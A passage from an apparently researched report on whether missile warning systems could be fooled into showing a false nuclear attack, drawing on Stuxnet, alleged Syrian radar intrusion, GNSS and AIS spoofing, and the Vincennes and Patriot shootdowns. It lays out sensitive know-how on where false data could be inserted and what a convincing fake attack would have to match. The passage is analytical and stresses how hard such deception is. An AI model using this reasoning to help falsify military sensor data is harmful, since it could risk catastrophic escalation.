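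| Altering data between sensor and display | A closed military network, through a breach, an insider or a supplier | One, several or all, depending on where the change happens | Direct feeds, and calls to sensor crews |
| Misusing test data | The test equipment or the people who run it | Every post that the live system serves | Direct feeds, and the test schedule |

A real rocket passes the test of dual phenomenology because satellites can detect its heat and radar can detect its echo. Jason Fritz's 2009 study, *Hacking Nuclear Command and Control*, suggests that terrorists might launch a non-nuclear missile to create a false warning, since far more states own such missiles than nuclear weapons. However, the satellites that detect the launch also locate it, so it is hard for the deceiver to stay hidden. Only a state with a large arsenal could launch enough rockets to imitate a mass attack.

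Faking a missile's radar echo is difficult. A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return, and direction from where the echo arrives. A transmitter can imitate a more distant object by sending back a delayed copy of the pulse, but the copy normally still arrives from the transmitter's own direction. Because a missile crosses the sky, a stationary transmitter would usually produce a track that no missile could follow. An intruder might also be able to use a radar to get into the network behind it. Futter quotes a 2013 press report on American options against Syria, according to which jamming aircraft can send a radar false information that then enters the air defence network.

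Infrared satellites are easier to blind than to deceive. Edward Geist, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, told Coda Story that the vehicles carrying Russia's mobile missiles aim lasers at satellites to hide their movements. A blinded satellite might alarm officers in a crisis, but it could not confirm a false radar track.

If an intruder alters the data instead, the result depends on where he does it. Near a sensor, he can send the same false records to every post that receives its feed, so the posts would find no discrepancy by comparing them, but the other sensors would contradict the one he controls. In NORAD's central computers, he could make satellites and radars appear to agree. The false attack of November 1979 appeared in these computers, and according to Harold Brown's memo on it, in the papers of Odom and colleagues, the system automatically sends such warnings to command centres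 in the United States, Canada and Britain. But the feeds that go directly from the sensors to the posts would still contradict the false warning. To deceive every post, an intruder would have to corrupt the satellite and radar data before they branch off to the different posts, or corrupt both the central computers and all the direct feeds.

Test data would save the intruder much of this work, because exercise planners have already built a plausible attack in the right format. But the data may not match conditions when the intruder releases it. The satellites may be in different positions, and the scenario may include a radar that is out of service. Officers should also know when tests are due, so if the intruder waited for a real exercise, they would first suspect stray test data.

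### What a false mass attack would have to match

Fritz argues that a deception would need to be believable only for "the first 15 minutes or so". That is a long time compared with November 1979, when officers dismissed the false attack in less than six minutes. To last 15 minutes, a false mass attack would have to satisfy them on several points at once:

- The missiles must rise from places where the enemy has silos, mobile launchers or submarines, and in numbers that those places could hold.
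- The launches must follow a timetable that makes military sense. Missiles that leave at random moments look like a computer fault.
- Each course must lead to a plausible target, and every satellite in view of a launch must report it from the correct angle.
- Each missile must appear on the right radar at the right minute and height, and must stay off radars that could not yet detect it.
- The direct feeds must show the same missiles as NORAD's processed results.
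- The crews at the radar sites and satellite ground stations must confirm the missiles when officers telephone them.

Calculating the false data is easy compared with making it consistent with the real sensors. Suppose an attack involves 200 missiles, and two satellites report on each missile every ten seconds for three minutes. (The real rates are secret, so these figures are only illustrative.) The intruder needs 200 × 2 × 18 = 7,200 satellite records, followed by the radar tracks, and a computer could calculate all of them from the physics of rocket flight. But the intruder also needs a current view of the sensors whose data he is falsifying, to know which radar is under repair that night and how much background noise each sensor normally produces.

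The telephone call is a further obstacle. A radar crew looks at data from its own site, so the intruder must either impersonate the crew or alter the data before it reaches the crew's screens, at every site that officers might call. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, a short article from a German research institute, warns that attackers could use deepfakes to place false superiors in the conferences that assess an alarm. A forged voice is more useful when the intruder joins or places a call than when an officer dials a number he knows, because the intruder would then have to redirect the call as well.

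Fritz suggests that an intruder could get around some of these checks by overloading the network after creating the alarm, so that operators could no longer verify it. The sudden loss of communications might even look like the effect of a first nuclear explosion. The intruder would not need to forge every confirmation, but would have to block all the independent routes at once. If a single direct feed kept working and showed no missiles, officers would have good reason to suspect a computer attack.

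The false attack must also make political sense. Russia's command system once sent a preliminary launch command by mistake. Podvig told Coda Story that only one division command post carried out the procedure, while the rest assumed an error because tension had not risen beforehand. He contrasts this with the American alarms caused by a faulty chip, when staff suspected a mistake but followed the procedure anyway. He concludes that "people may or may not use their judgment". A deceiver therefore cannot count on every post reacting the same way.

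### Why a small attack is easier to fake and harder to sell

A single false missile avoids most of these difficulties, because the intruder has to fabricate few records and a gap in coverage might explain why a second sensor has not confirmed it. But a single missile gives a leader little reason to hurry.

A small attack is more believable if it seems to come from a small arsenal. Fritz thinks North Korea's unpredictability could help a spoofed launch pass as real, and one or two missiles might be about what American officers would expect from that country. But so few missiles would threaten only a tiny part of the American arsenal, and the president could wait to see whether they landed.

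A false warning of a missile heading for the capital from a nearby submarine would put more pressure on a leader, who might expect to die before making a decision. But the missile's short flight time would limit how long the deception could last.

### Stuxnet and the 2007 strike on Syria

The computer worm Stuxnet showed that an attacker can falsify what an opponent sees on his screens. Lindsay treats it as an American and Israeli operation. The worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, by interfering with valves and with the speed of the machines. Engineers who took the code apart found that it also recorded normal readings and replayed them to the plant's monitoring system during the sabotage, so the plant appeared to its operators to be running normally.

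Natanz had no connection to the internet. According to Futter, an employee probably carried the worm in unknowingly, on a memory stick or something similar. The worm relied on five previously unknown software flaws, and its makers had spent a long time mapping the plant's systems.

Stuxnet proves that software can come between a sensor and a screen, even on an isolated network, and mislead the people monitoring it, but not that an intruder could fake an attack. The worm replayed genuine readings from the plant, and nobody has a recording of a real nuclear attack to replay. The nearest thing is an exercise scenario. The operators also had innocent explanations for the broken machines. One of the operation's architects told the journalist David Sanger that the planners expected Iran to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence.

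The evidence from Syria is weaker. In 2007 Israeli F-15s and F-16s, which are not stealth aircraft, bombed a suspected nuclear site at al-Kibar without Syrian air defences detecting them. Press reports credited a program called Suter, which supposedly let the attackers view the Syrian radars' output, then take control of the sensors and point them away from the approaching aircraft. Futter calls this use of Suter "alleged" and says how it worked is still unclear. The attackers might have beamed code into a radar from the air, or compromised the system before the raid. Without technical evidence, outsiders cannot rule out ordinary jamming.

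If the reports are true, a state has manipulated a working military radar network at a moment it chose. The reports describe an intrusion that hid real aircraft from Syria, but an intruder with that much control might also be able to add false tracks. Syria, however, had no missile warning satellites that could have contradicted such tracks.

Both operations hid something real, which is easier in one important respect than faking an attack, because nobody has a reason to check a screen that looks normal. Stuxnet's deception could therefore continue until someone grew suspicious for other reasons. When a warning screen shows incoming missiles, officers immediately hold a conference, and their first task is to find out whether the missiles exist.

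### The argument that warning systems are vulnerable

Futter first argues that complex software contains more errors, which hackers use to break in. He quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann: "If an event can happen accidentally, it often could be caused intentionally." The American false alarms give this rule some support, but officers rejected them within minutes, so an intruder who merely reproduced one would probably fail.

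Fritz thought that creating false signals would be "relatively easy" for someone already inside the system, but that getting in would be hard because warning computers are probably on closed networks. Intruders have entered such networks before. According to Futter, malware that Russia had reportedly designed breached classified American networks in 2008 through an infected memory stick left in a car park. Fritz writes that in an exercise called Eligible Receiver, hackers working for the National Security Agency penetrated dozens of critical Pentagon systems and reached the command and control system of American forces in the Pacific, where they could have altered data.

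An intruder could also tamper with parts at the factory, without needing to break into the finished network. During the 1980s the CIA fed flawed computer chips and rewritten software to the Soviet arms industry, although historians dispute how far the operation went. Several experts told Futter in confidence that some nuclear states use foreign hardware and software in their weapons and command systems, where such tampering would be possible.

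Official reviews have found reasons for concern, though mostly about parts of the nuclear system other than early warning. Fritz reports that a Pentagon investigation found a possible "electronic back door" into the network that sends launch orders to Trident submarines, and that crews then received new instructions for checking those orders. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that American nuclear weapons may be vulnerable to highly sophisticated cyberattacks. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened an audit in January of how well the Pentagon reduces cybersecurity risks in its high-risk nuclear command systems. The announcement contains no findings. None of these reviews shows that an outsider could make NORAD's officers see missiles that do not exist.

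### Why an intruder would probably struggle

Lindsay argues that the difficulty of getting secret control over a nuclear command network "cannot be overstated". An intruder needs long reconnaissance, expert knowledge of the particular equipment, and rehearsals, and must understand how the staff will react when something looks wrong. He must then monitor and adjust the operation unnoticed. He also has to build his tools for one target that he cannot fully reproduce, whereas a missile designer can test a weapon on a range. Lindsay considers this hard even for mature intelligence agencies, and expects non-state groups to have little ability to do it.

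States have more skill but less motive. Lindsay thinks a state that interferes with a rival's nuclear command system will want nuclear weapons as insurance in case the operation fails. Such a state is also a likely target if the rival believes the false warning. One of his 21 routes from hacking to nuclear escalation involves a third party persuading one nuclear state that another is about to attack, but he adds that further assumptions are needed to explain why anyone would expect to gain from starting a nuclear war.

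An intruder might also lose access just when he wants to use it. Lindsay points out that military systems change once a war begins, because forces switch to modes they have kept in reserve and modify their equipment. Some of these changes could happen during a crisis, when false data would be most believable, and might close a route that the intruder had prepared over several years of peace.

Old equipment offers some protection too. In 2013 General Robert Kehler, then the head of STRATCOM, told Congress that much of the nuclear command system still used old links, some of them hard-wired point to point, which made an external cyber threat "very difficult". A former official told Futter that Britain's firing chain was safe "precisely because it is so outdated". Kehler said he was confident that American nuclear systems had no significant vulnerability, but admitted in another interview that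 "we don't know what we don't know".

Hard-wired links mainly keep out remote attackers. They protect much less against a dishonest technician or a supplier who has tampered with a component.

### Is newer equipment making the system more uniform?

Lindsay recommends varied hardware and software as a defence against "technical monocultures", in which a flaw in one product gives an intruder access to many systems. The United States has this variety largely by accident. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a "patchwork" that grew over decades as separate military communities added their own equipment, and that last had a major upgrade in the 1980s. According to the Congressional Research Service, the network's roughly 250 systems belong to several services, commands and other parts of the Pentagon. An intruder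 who breaks into one does not automatically get into the others.

The number 250 is too high a measure of protection against false warnings, because it includes radios, aircraft and terminals that carry orders out to the forces. That protection depends on how many separate paths bring sensor data to the officers who judge it.

Upgrades could reduce the variety that remains. Cortino and Murphy write that the Pentagon is moving nuclear communications to "internet-like networks" and digital services that it may not have tested under every damaged or disrupted condition. They list cyberattacks and AI-enabled deception among the dangers the network must withstand. Fritz quoted a 2006 assessment that communications based on internet technology had not yet proved dependable enough to carry nuclear messages quickly. Twenty years later, it is still unclear how such networks would perform in a nuclear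 crisis.

Newer technology also makes it harder for an intruder on the communication line to insert a false record than it was in 1980. Modern cryptography lets a receiver check that a message came from the right sensor and that nobody changed it on the way, and Lindsay expects better authentication and monitoring to help operators catch errors. But authentication cannot expose a record that was false before the sensor's computer signed it. If many sites run the same software, one corrupted update could cause several of them to send false data with valid signatures.

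Modernisation therefore probably makes a crude intrusion less likely to succeed and a skilled one more damaging. Nobody outside the government can say which effect is larger, because it depends on how much software and how many ground stations the satellite and radar channels now share. Hayes found some sharing between the strategic and regional warning systems, but that does not show that satellites and radars share a weakness that would let one intruder falsify both.

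An intruder could do harm without displaying any false missiles, by making officers distrust accurate data. Sharon Weiner told Coda Story that officers might receive good data and still "assume that your adversary would fake it". If the officers of 1979 had just found an intruder in their direct feeds, they would have had much less reason to trust those feeds when they showed no missiles.

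## What does the spoofing of satellite navigation and ship tracking show?

False navigation signals reach ships and aircraft every day. Benoit Figuet, a Zurich researcher who tracks such interference, says it affects around 900 flights a day (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). No intruder is known to have shown warning officers a false missile attack, so these incidents are useful evidence of what people do when someone deliberately falsifies data they depend on. But navigation receivers work differently from missile warning sensors, so only some of the lessons apply to missile warning.

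### Why navigation signals are easy to counterfeit

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, supply position and time. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when its signal left. A receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light, c, to get its distance from the satellite. Because the receiver's own clock is imprecise, every measurement contains the same clock error:

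measured distance = true distance + c × clock error

A satellite navigation receiver solves for three coordinates and its own clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. If one signal seems to arrive a microsecond late, the measured distance to that satellite grows by 300 m. Someone who controls the apparent delays can therefore choose the position and time the receiver displays.

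The genuine signals are easy to overpower because they travel more than 20,000 km. Suppose a satellite's antenna focuses its signal so that it reaches Earth as strongly as one from a 500-watt transmitter radiating in all directions from the same distance. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from a one-watt transmitter 10 km from the receiver would be (1 ÷ 10²) ÷ (500 ÷ 20,000²) = 8,000 times stronger.

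Jamming drowns satellite signals in noise, so the receiver can't calculate a position and the user usually notices. A spoofed receiver still shows a position, but the wrong one. ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* also describes "meaconing", in which an attacker captures real satellite signals and rebroadcasts them.

Civilian navigation signals follow a published format so that any company can build a receiver, and most carry no proof of their origin. A simple receiver doesn't measure direction, so it cannot detect that signals supposedly from all over the sky are coming from one hilltop. Armed forces have encrypted navigation signals that a forger cannot generate without the key, but these are as weak as civilian signals, so an enemy can still jam them.

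### The record in the Baltic, the Mediterranean and the Gulf

In 2017 about twenty merchant ships in the Black Sea displayed false positions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ghost Ships and Off-Target Cruise Missiles* (2017) connected the episode with Russian efforts to defeat precision weapons. Interference became a serious problem for shipping and aviation after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and both sides began using large numbers of drones.

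Sweden and five neighbouring states counted nearly 123,000 flights with satellite navigation interference between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April, interference affected more than 27 per cent of flights in the region. The six states traced the sources to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov, all in Russia. Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency reports that the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, concluded later that year that Russia had violated the main treaty on civil aviation.

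The number of incidents has fluctuated. Sweden's transport agency received 55 reports in 2023, 495 in 2024 and 733 in the first eight months of 2025, according to Polskie Radio. Reports peaked at 248 in June 2025, but there were only 38 in the first months of 2026, according to Dnes.bg's *Как руската електронна война принуждава корабите да се откажат от GPS?*, a Bulgarian summary of an investigation by *The Times*. At sea, a station on the Danish island of Bornholm had recorded 30 cases by August 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 (Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026)).

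Israel's military acknowledged in April 2024 that it was disrupting GPS to protect the country from attack. Aircraft and mobile phones in the eastern Mediterranean showed their location as Beirut airport.

The worst outbreak of interference at sea was in the Gulf. Within a day of the United States and Israel attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships, and some appeared on maps at airports or a nuclear power plant. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that count from the shipping intelligence firm Windward. Windward counted more than 1,650 ships on 7 March alone, according to *GPS Jamming Explained* (Shukla, 2026). A rival firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, counted only 655 vessels up to 3 March, so the totals depend heavily on how analysts define an incident.

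### Shield or threat?

The armed forces in the Gulf were trying to throw drones and missiles off course, and they affected merchant ships incidentally. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told Hunt that jamming and spoofing are an "easy, straightforward shield" against drones. Todd Humphreys, who studies GNSS interference at the University of Texas, thought in September 2025 that Russian interference from places far from the front, such as Kaliningrad, was more likely to be offensive (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025)).

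Later events weaken his argument for some of these places. Interference in the Baltic rose again in 2026 after Ukrainian drones repeatedly hit Russian ports there, including Ust-Luga, according to ERR News' *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions*. A transmitter near those ports now has an obvious defensive purpose, but it can also intimidate neighbouring countries, and its signal is the same for both purposes.

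Establishing who is responsible for interference can take a long time, especially if the transmitter moves. On 9 November 2026, about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands had GPS trouble for around twenty minutes. One analysis pointed to a jammer at sea level, 150 to 200 km north of the island of Texel, where six Russian-flagged ships were sailing. A week later, when IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) appeared, nobody had shown that any of them was the source. After two days of severe interference around Stockholm later that month, Swedish officials told a television channel that they had probably never seen so much over so long a period, but they had no firm evidence against any country (TV3's *Baltijos regione užfiksuoti neįprasti GPS trikdžiai*).

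### What happens in the cockpit

GPS feeds several systems on an aircraft, so one false signal can corrupt the map, the clocks and the weather radar together. Because of this common-cause error, a pilot who compares two of these instruments may see matching readings that are both wrong. Spoofing can also set off the ground proximity alarm, with its instruction to pull up, when the aircraft is at a safe height, and some pilots switch the alarm off.

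Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that the "true danger" was that such warnings were becoming normal and crews might stop trusting them. Harold Brown had the same worry about missile warning officers in 1980. Pilots hear false alarms much more often than those officers did, so their experience is probably a better guide to how people react to repeated false alarms.

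Flights usually stay safe because pilots can navigate without satellites, using ground beacons or inertial instruments, which calculate position from the aircraft's own movements. Estonian officials told ERR News that controllers still have accurate aircraft positions and that flying has not become riskier. Tallinn's airport is unaffected because the curve of the Earth blocks the interfering signal at low altitude, just as it hides a newly launched missile from radar.

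On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet bound for Grozny, in southern Russia, crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. According to a preliminary report by Kazakhstan's transport ministry, the crew had told controllers they had lost GPS and had tried to land using an older radio beacon. The report also described damage from objects outside the aircraft. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near the jet. The loss of GPS took away a precise landing aid in airspace where Russian forces were trying to shoot down Ukrainian drones, but it did not bring the jet down.

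### How far authentication has spread

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), operational since 24 July 2025, lets civilian receivers check that navigation data came from Galileo satellites. A satellite sends a short code calculated with a secret key, then releases the key about half a minute later so that receivers can check the code. A forger who waits for the key can calculate valid codes, but they arrive too late. The receiver needs its own roughly accurate clock to detect the delay.

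OSNMA authenticates the message but not the signal's travel time, which determines the measured distance to the satellite. An attacker can therefore still shift a receiver's position by rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay. Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service addresses this by encrypting the ranging signal. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* describes the service's first real-world test, on 16 September 2026, when five satellites transmitted the new signal for two hours. One receiver was on Andøya, the island where the Norwegian research rocket was launched in 1995. The service still has to go through validation in 2027.

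Few vehicles have this protection so far. Since December 2025, newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must record driving time with a tachograph that uses OSNMA (European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026)). Aviation standards bodies are only now adding OSNMA to their receiver specifications, which the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* calls a first step. GPS has no equivalent in general civilian use, although an American advisory board has recommended a similar service (Damy (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!*). Neither Galileo service stops jamming.

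### Ships that report their own positions

The Automatic Identification System, or AIS, gives a deceiver another way to make a ship appear somewhere it is not. Large ships must carry an AIS transmitter, which broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed by radio so that nearby vessels can avoid them. Receivers on shore and on satellites also collect these broadcasts, and websites such as MarineTraffic publish them. The position normally comes from the ship's own GNSS receiver, and AIS does not check that it is true.

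A false position can enter at three points:

| Cause | Is the ship transmitting? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's receiver accepts false GNSS signals | Yes, and the crew may not know that the position is wrong | Ships in the Gulf that appeared at airports in 2026 |
| The crew deliberately broadcasts a false position | Yes | Four tankers that probably hid visits to Russian ports in 2023 |
| Someone adds an invented track to the data feeding the websites | No | Nine Swedish warships in February 2021 |

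The monitoring group Global Fishing Watch exposed the tankers by comparing their broadcasts with satellite images. The Swedish warships' false tracks came from data injection, and they led Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at the group, to a much larger set of false tracks.

### Warships that were somewhere else

Sweden's navy confirmed that the nine tracks were false, but at first Bergman could not distinguish them from real ones. He then looked at the information in AIS messages beyond the position and speed shown on a map, and found a pattern that only the false tracks shared. He searched a worldwide database for the same pattern. He reports in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* that it appeared in the tracks of nearly 100 warships, mostly American and European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

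Bergman tested the result by comparing the tracks of 15 ships with European radar and optical satellite images taken at the same times. The images showed no ship at the reported position wherever a track had the suspicious pattern, but did show one there when the same ships had normal tracks. One false track put the USNS Bruce C. Heezen, an American survey vessel about 100 m long, in the North Sea. The radar image did not show it, although two fishing boats about a third of its length were clearly visible nearby.

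The check on normal tracks shows that these ships could be seen in the images when they were present. The evidence is therefore strong for those 15 ships and weaker for the rest, for which Bergman had only the pattern.

Some of the false tracks looked like provocations. They showed 11 warships from NATO countries and their allies entering Russian waters near Kaliningrad and Murmansk or disputed waters around Crimea. Others showed two Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters. Bergman did not know who had made them. A receiver in Gdynia, Poland, supposedly picked up a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away, but such antennas normally reach about 60 miles at most, so someone probably inserted that record without broadcasting anything by radio.

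### HMS Defender, June 2021

On 18 and 19 June 2021, false AIS ship-tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen sailing from Odessa in Ukraine to Sevastopol, Russia's naval base in Crimea. The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* puts the false track within two nautical miles of the base. A live webcam showed both ships still tied up in Odessa, about 300 km away.

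On 23 June, four days after the faked voyage, Defender actually sailed past Crimea and entered waters that Russia claims and most other countries consider Ukrainian. Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, but Britain denied this.

Anders Puck Nielsen, a Danish naval analyst, told Bateman (2021) that he suspected the false track of *HMS Defender* was a warning to the crews. This is plausible, but it is still not known who faked the track. There is no sign that Russian forces acted on it. They could presumably see on their coastal radars that no destroyer was approaching Sevastopol, so the track was better suited to misleading the public.

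Global Fishing Watch thinks the real passage could have gone worse if Defender had switched off its AIS, as warships are allowed to. The ship's broadcast showed it only about 1.8 nautical miles inside the disputed zone, on a steady course. Without this record, someone could have published a false track that showed it closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively, and a harbour webcam would not have helped to disprove it.

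### What carries over to nuclear warning

Missiles do not broadcast their positions to the enemy, so a deceiver has no equivalent of AIS to exploit at the sensor. The forger of the warship tracks more closely resembles an intruder who inserts false records between a sensor and a display. The forger could imitate the format well enough to pass at first glance, but could not add ships to satellite images that someone else controlled. Dual phenomenology relies on the same kind of independent check.

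Bergman worked on the warship data for months, and the radar satellites he used imaged any given place in Europe only about every other day. Officers judging a missile attack have only minutes, so they need independent sensors that are already collecting data and sending it to them.

GNSS time could be a more direct weakness. Communication networks often use it to synchronise distant sites, but how far nuclear command networks depend on it is not public. A false time could make accurate reports disagree. If a radar's clock were wrong by one second, a missile travelling at 7 km a second might appear 7 km from its true position. Spoofing time would be more useful for discrediting a real warning or breaking communications than for faking a missile attack. Good local clocks limit the damage. An atomic clock accurate to one part in a trillion drifts by less than a tenth of a microsecond a day,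 so a site that detects the interference can ignore GNSS for some time.

Spoofing is more likely to lead to a nuclear crisis through its effects on ships and aircraft. A false track can give a government a pretext or convince the public that an enemy has crossed a border, but officers with their own radar can see that it is false. If spoofing leads a real aircraft or warship across the border, the intrusion is harder to dismiss because radar will confirm it. The Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter shot down in September 1983 had strayed into Soviet airspace because of an ordinary navigation error, not spoofing. Two weeks later, the United States promised to open GPS to civilian aircraft to help prevent such errors.

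## When have trained crews killed people after misreading their sensors?

On 3 July 1988, almost five years after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a routine trip from Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, to Dubai, but the cruiser's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter coming to attack their ship. Nobody had tampered with their sensors, and the ship's radar tracked the airliner accurately from take-off until the missiles hit.

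The officers who dismissed the false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 worked in peacetime. The crew of the Vincennes made their mistake during a gunfight, so it is better evidence of how trained people judge whether an apparent attack is real once a war has started.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

American warships were in the Gulf to escort tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, the rules for commanders made clear that they could fire without being shot at first. By July 1988 Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft. He had also been warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

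The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the events from the Vincennes's data tapes and its crew's testimony. On the morning of the downing, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. At 06:43 GMT the Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on the boats, and the Airbus took off four minutes later.

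| Time (GMT) | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft at 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away | They labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles | An operator reported a military signal, and others repeated "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | They told their commander that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
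| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | Rogers held his fire |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles | Reports that it was descending began |
| 06:54:05 | About 12,400 feet at 12 miles | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet at 8 miles | The first missile hit |

A standing order required the label "assumed enemy" for every aircraft coming from Iran. The F-14 report came from the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The Airbus sent an ordinary code, 6760 in Mode III, which any aircraft can use. But one operator briefly saw code 1100 in Mode II, which was associated with Iranian F-14s in the ship's intelligence.

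That operator had selected the airliner as it took off, then left his equipment set to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft flew away. Fogarty's team thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day let signals carry unusually far. The ship's main computer never linked the code to the airliner.

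A crew member checked the civilian flight schedule but found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. The crew broadcast repeated warnings, but the pilots were probably too busy climbing to monitor the civilian distress frequency. On the military frequency, the crew addressed the aircraft as an "Iranian fighter" and then as an "Iranian F-14".

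Meanwhile the forward gun jammed. The ship was moving at 30 knots, and it turned so sharply to aim its other gun that books and equipment fell off the desks. Rogers first heard of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

### Scenario fulfilment

In the last minute, the petty officer who briefed the commanders on air traffic reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. By the end he was shouting. His own screen should have shown a steady climb. The Navy asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the difference between the tapes and the testimony. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced that an attack is coming fits the data to that expectation and may misperceive or reject whatever contradicts it.

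Three other crew members supported the report of a descent. But they were listening to the same circuit, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. Rogers's main adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking the screen in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he trusted. The large display Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time.

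Expectation affected their memories too. Several men remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet when the missiles were launched or when they hit. According to the tapes, it fell to that height 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

Rogers had asked his superior for permission to fire, and got it on condition that he warn the aircraft first. But headquarters could not verify the identification in the time available, so its approval was not evidence that the identification was correct. One officer on the Vincennes stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

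About 18 miles away, the crew of the frigate USS Sides also tracked the aircraft. Two men thought it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca and said they had reported this, but the officer responsible did not remember hearing it. The captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship. His decision was also easier because he was not fighting gunboats.

### What remains in dispute

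Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crowe argued that none was critical. He wrote that an attacker can send any IFF code or none, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked the ship. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, also supported Rogers's decision but thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computers, which seems hard to reconcile with Crowe's view.

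Nobody was punished. Investigators faulted one officer for not verifying what he told Rogers, and the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies him as Lustig. Crist had issued an administrative censure, but the defense secretary ordered it withdrawn when he approved the report.

Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. The investigation's own finding that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight weakens this case somewhat. The ship's radio warnings described it as operating in international waters.

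The emphasis on stress is also disputed. The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* describes a 1992 thesis that explains the shootdown through organisation and context instead. Some evidence in the official record supports this. Rogers had moved the ship's air defence coordination to an experienced officer beside him, but that officer also had to handle a radio circuit. His inexperienced replacement at the original console repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons during the firing sequence. Another operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles before he got one.

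The tapes also show that the Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the Sides was using. Another ship soon applied 4474 to an aircraft about 110 miles away that was flying at 448 knots, and an operator on the Vincennes called up that aircraft's data for five seconds. Two of the crew later remembered their target flying at 445 and 450 knots, but the airliner was flying at about 385. Fogarty's team ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between the ships, but someone might still have looked up the old number and seen the other aircraft's speed. This is only a guess, and it would not explain all the false reports.

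### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The crew of the Vincennes misread correct information from their computers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air defence missiles made the opposite mistake and trusted a system that was wrong. They shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. One was Lieutenant Nathan White, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* dates all three incidents to March and April 2003.

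*Patriot System Performance* (Defense Science Board, 2005), a report by a Pentagon advisory board, examined the incidents. The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar, but they had no general orders to defend against aircraft. A friendly plane was therefore in danger mainly if the system classified it as a missile. The board says the system misclassified friendly planes as each type of missile, but its public summary does not match each error to an aircraft.

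The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have corrected the error, but Mode IV, the military version in use, "performed very poorly". It had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries also lacked reliable links to other radars and headquarters, so a crew could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The F-16 pilot likewise mistook a friendly radar for an enemy one.

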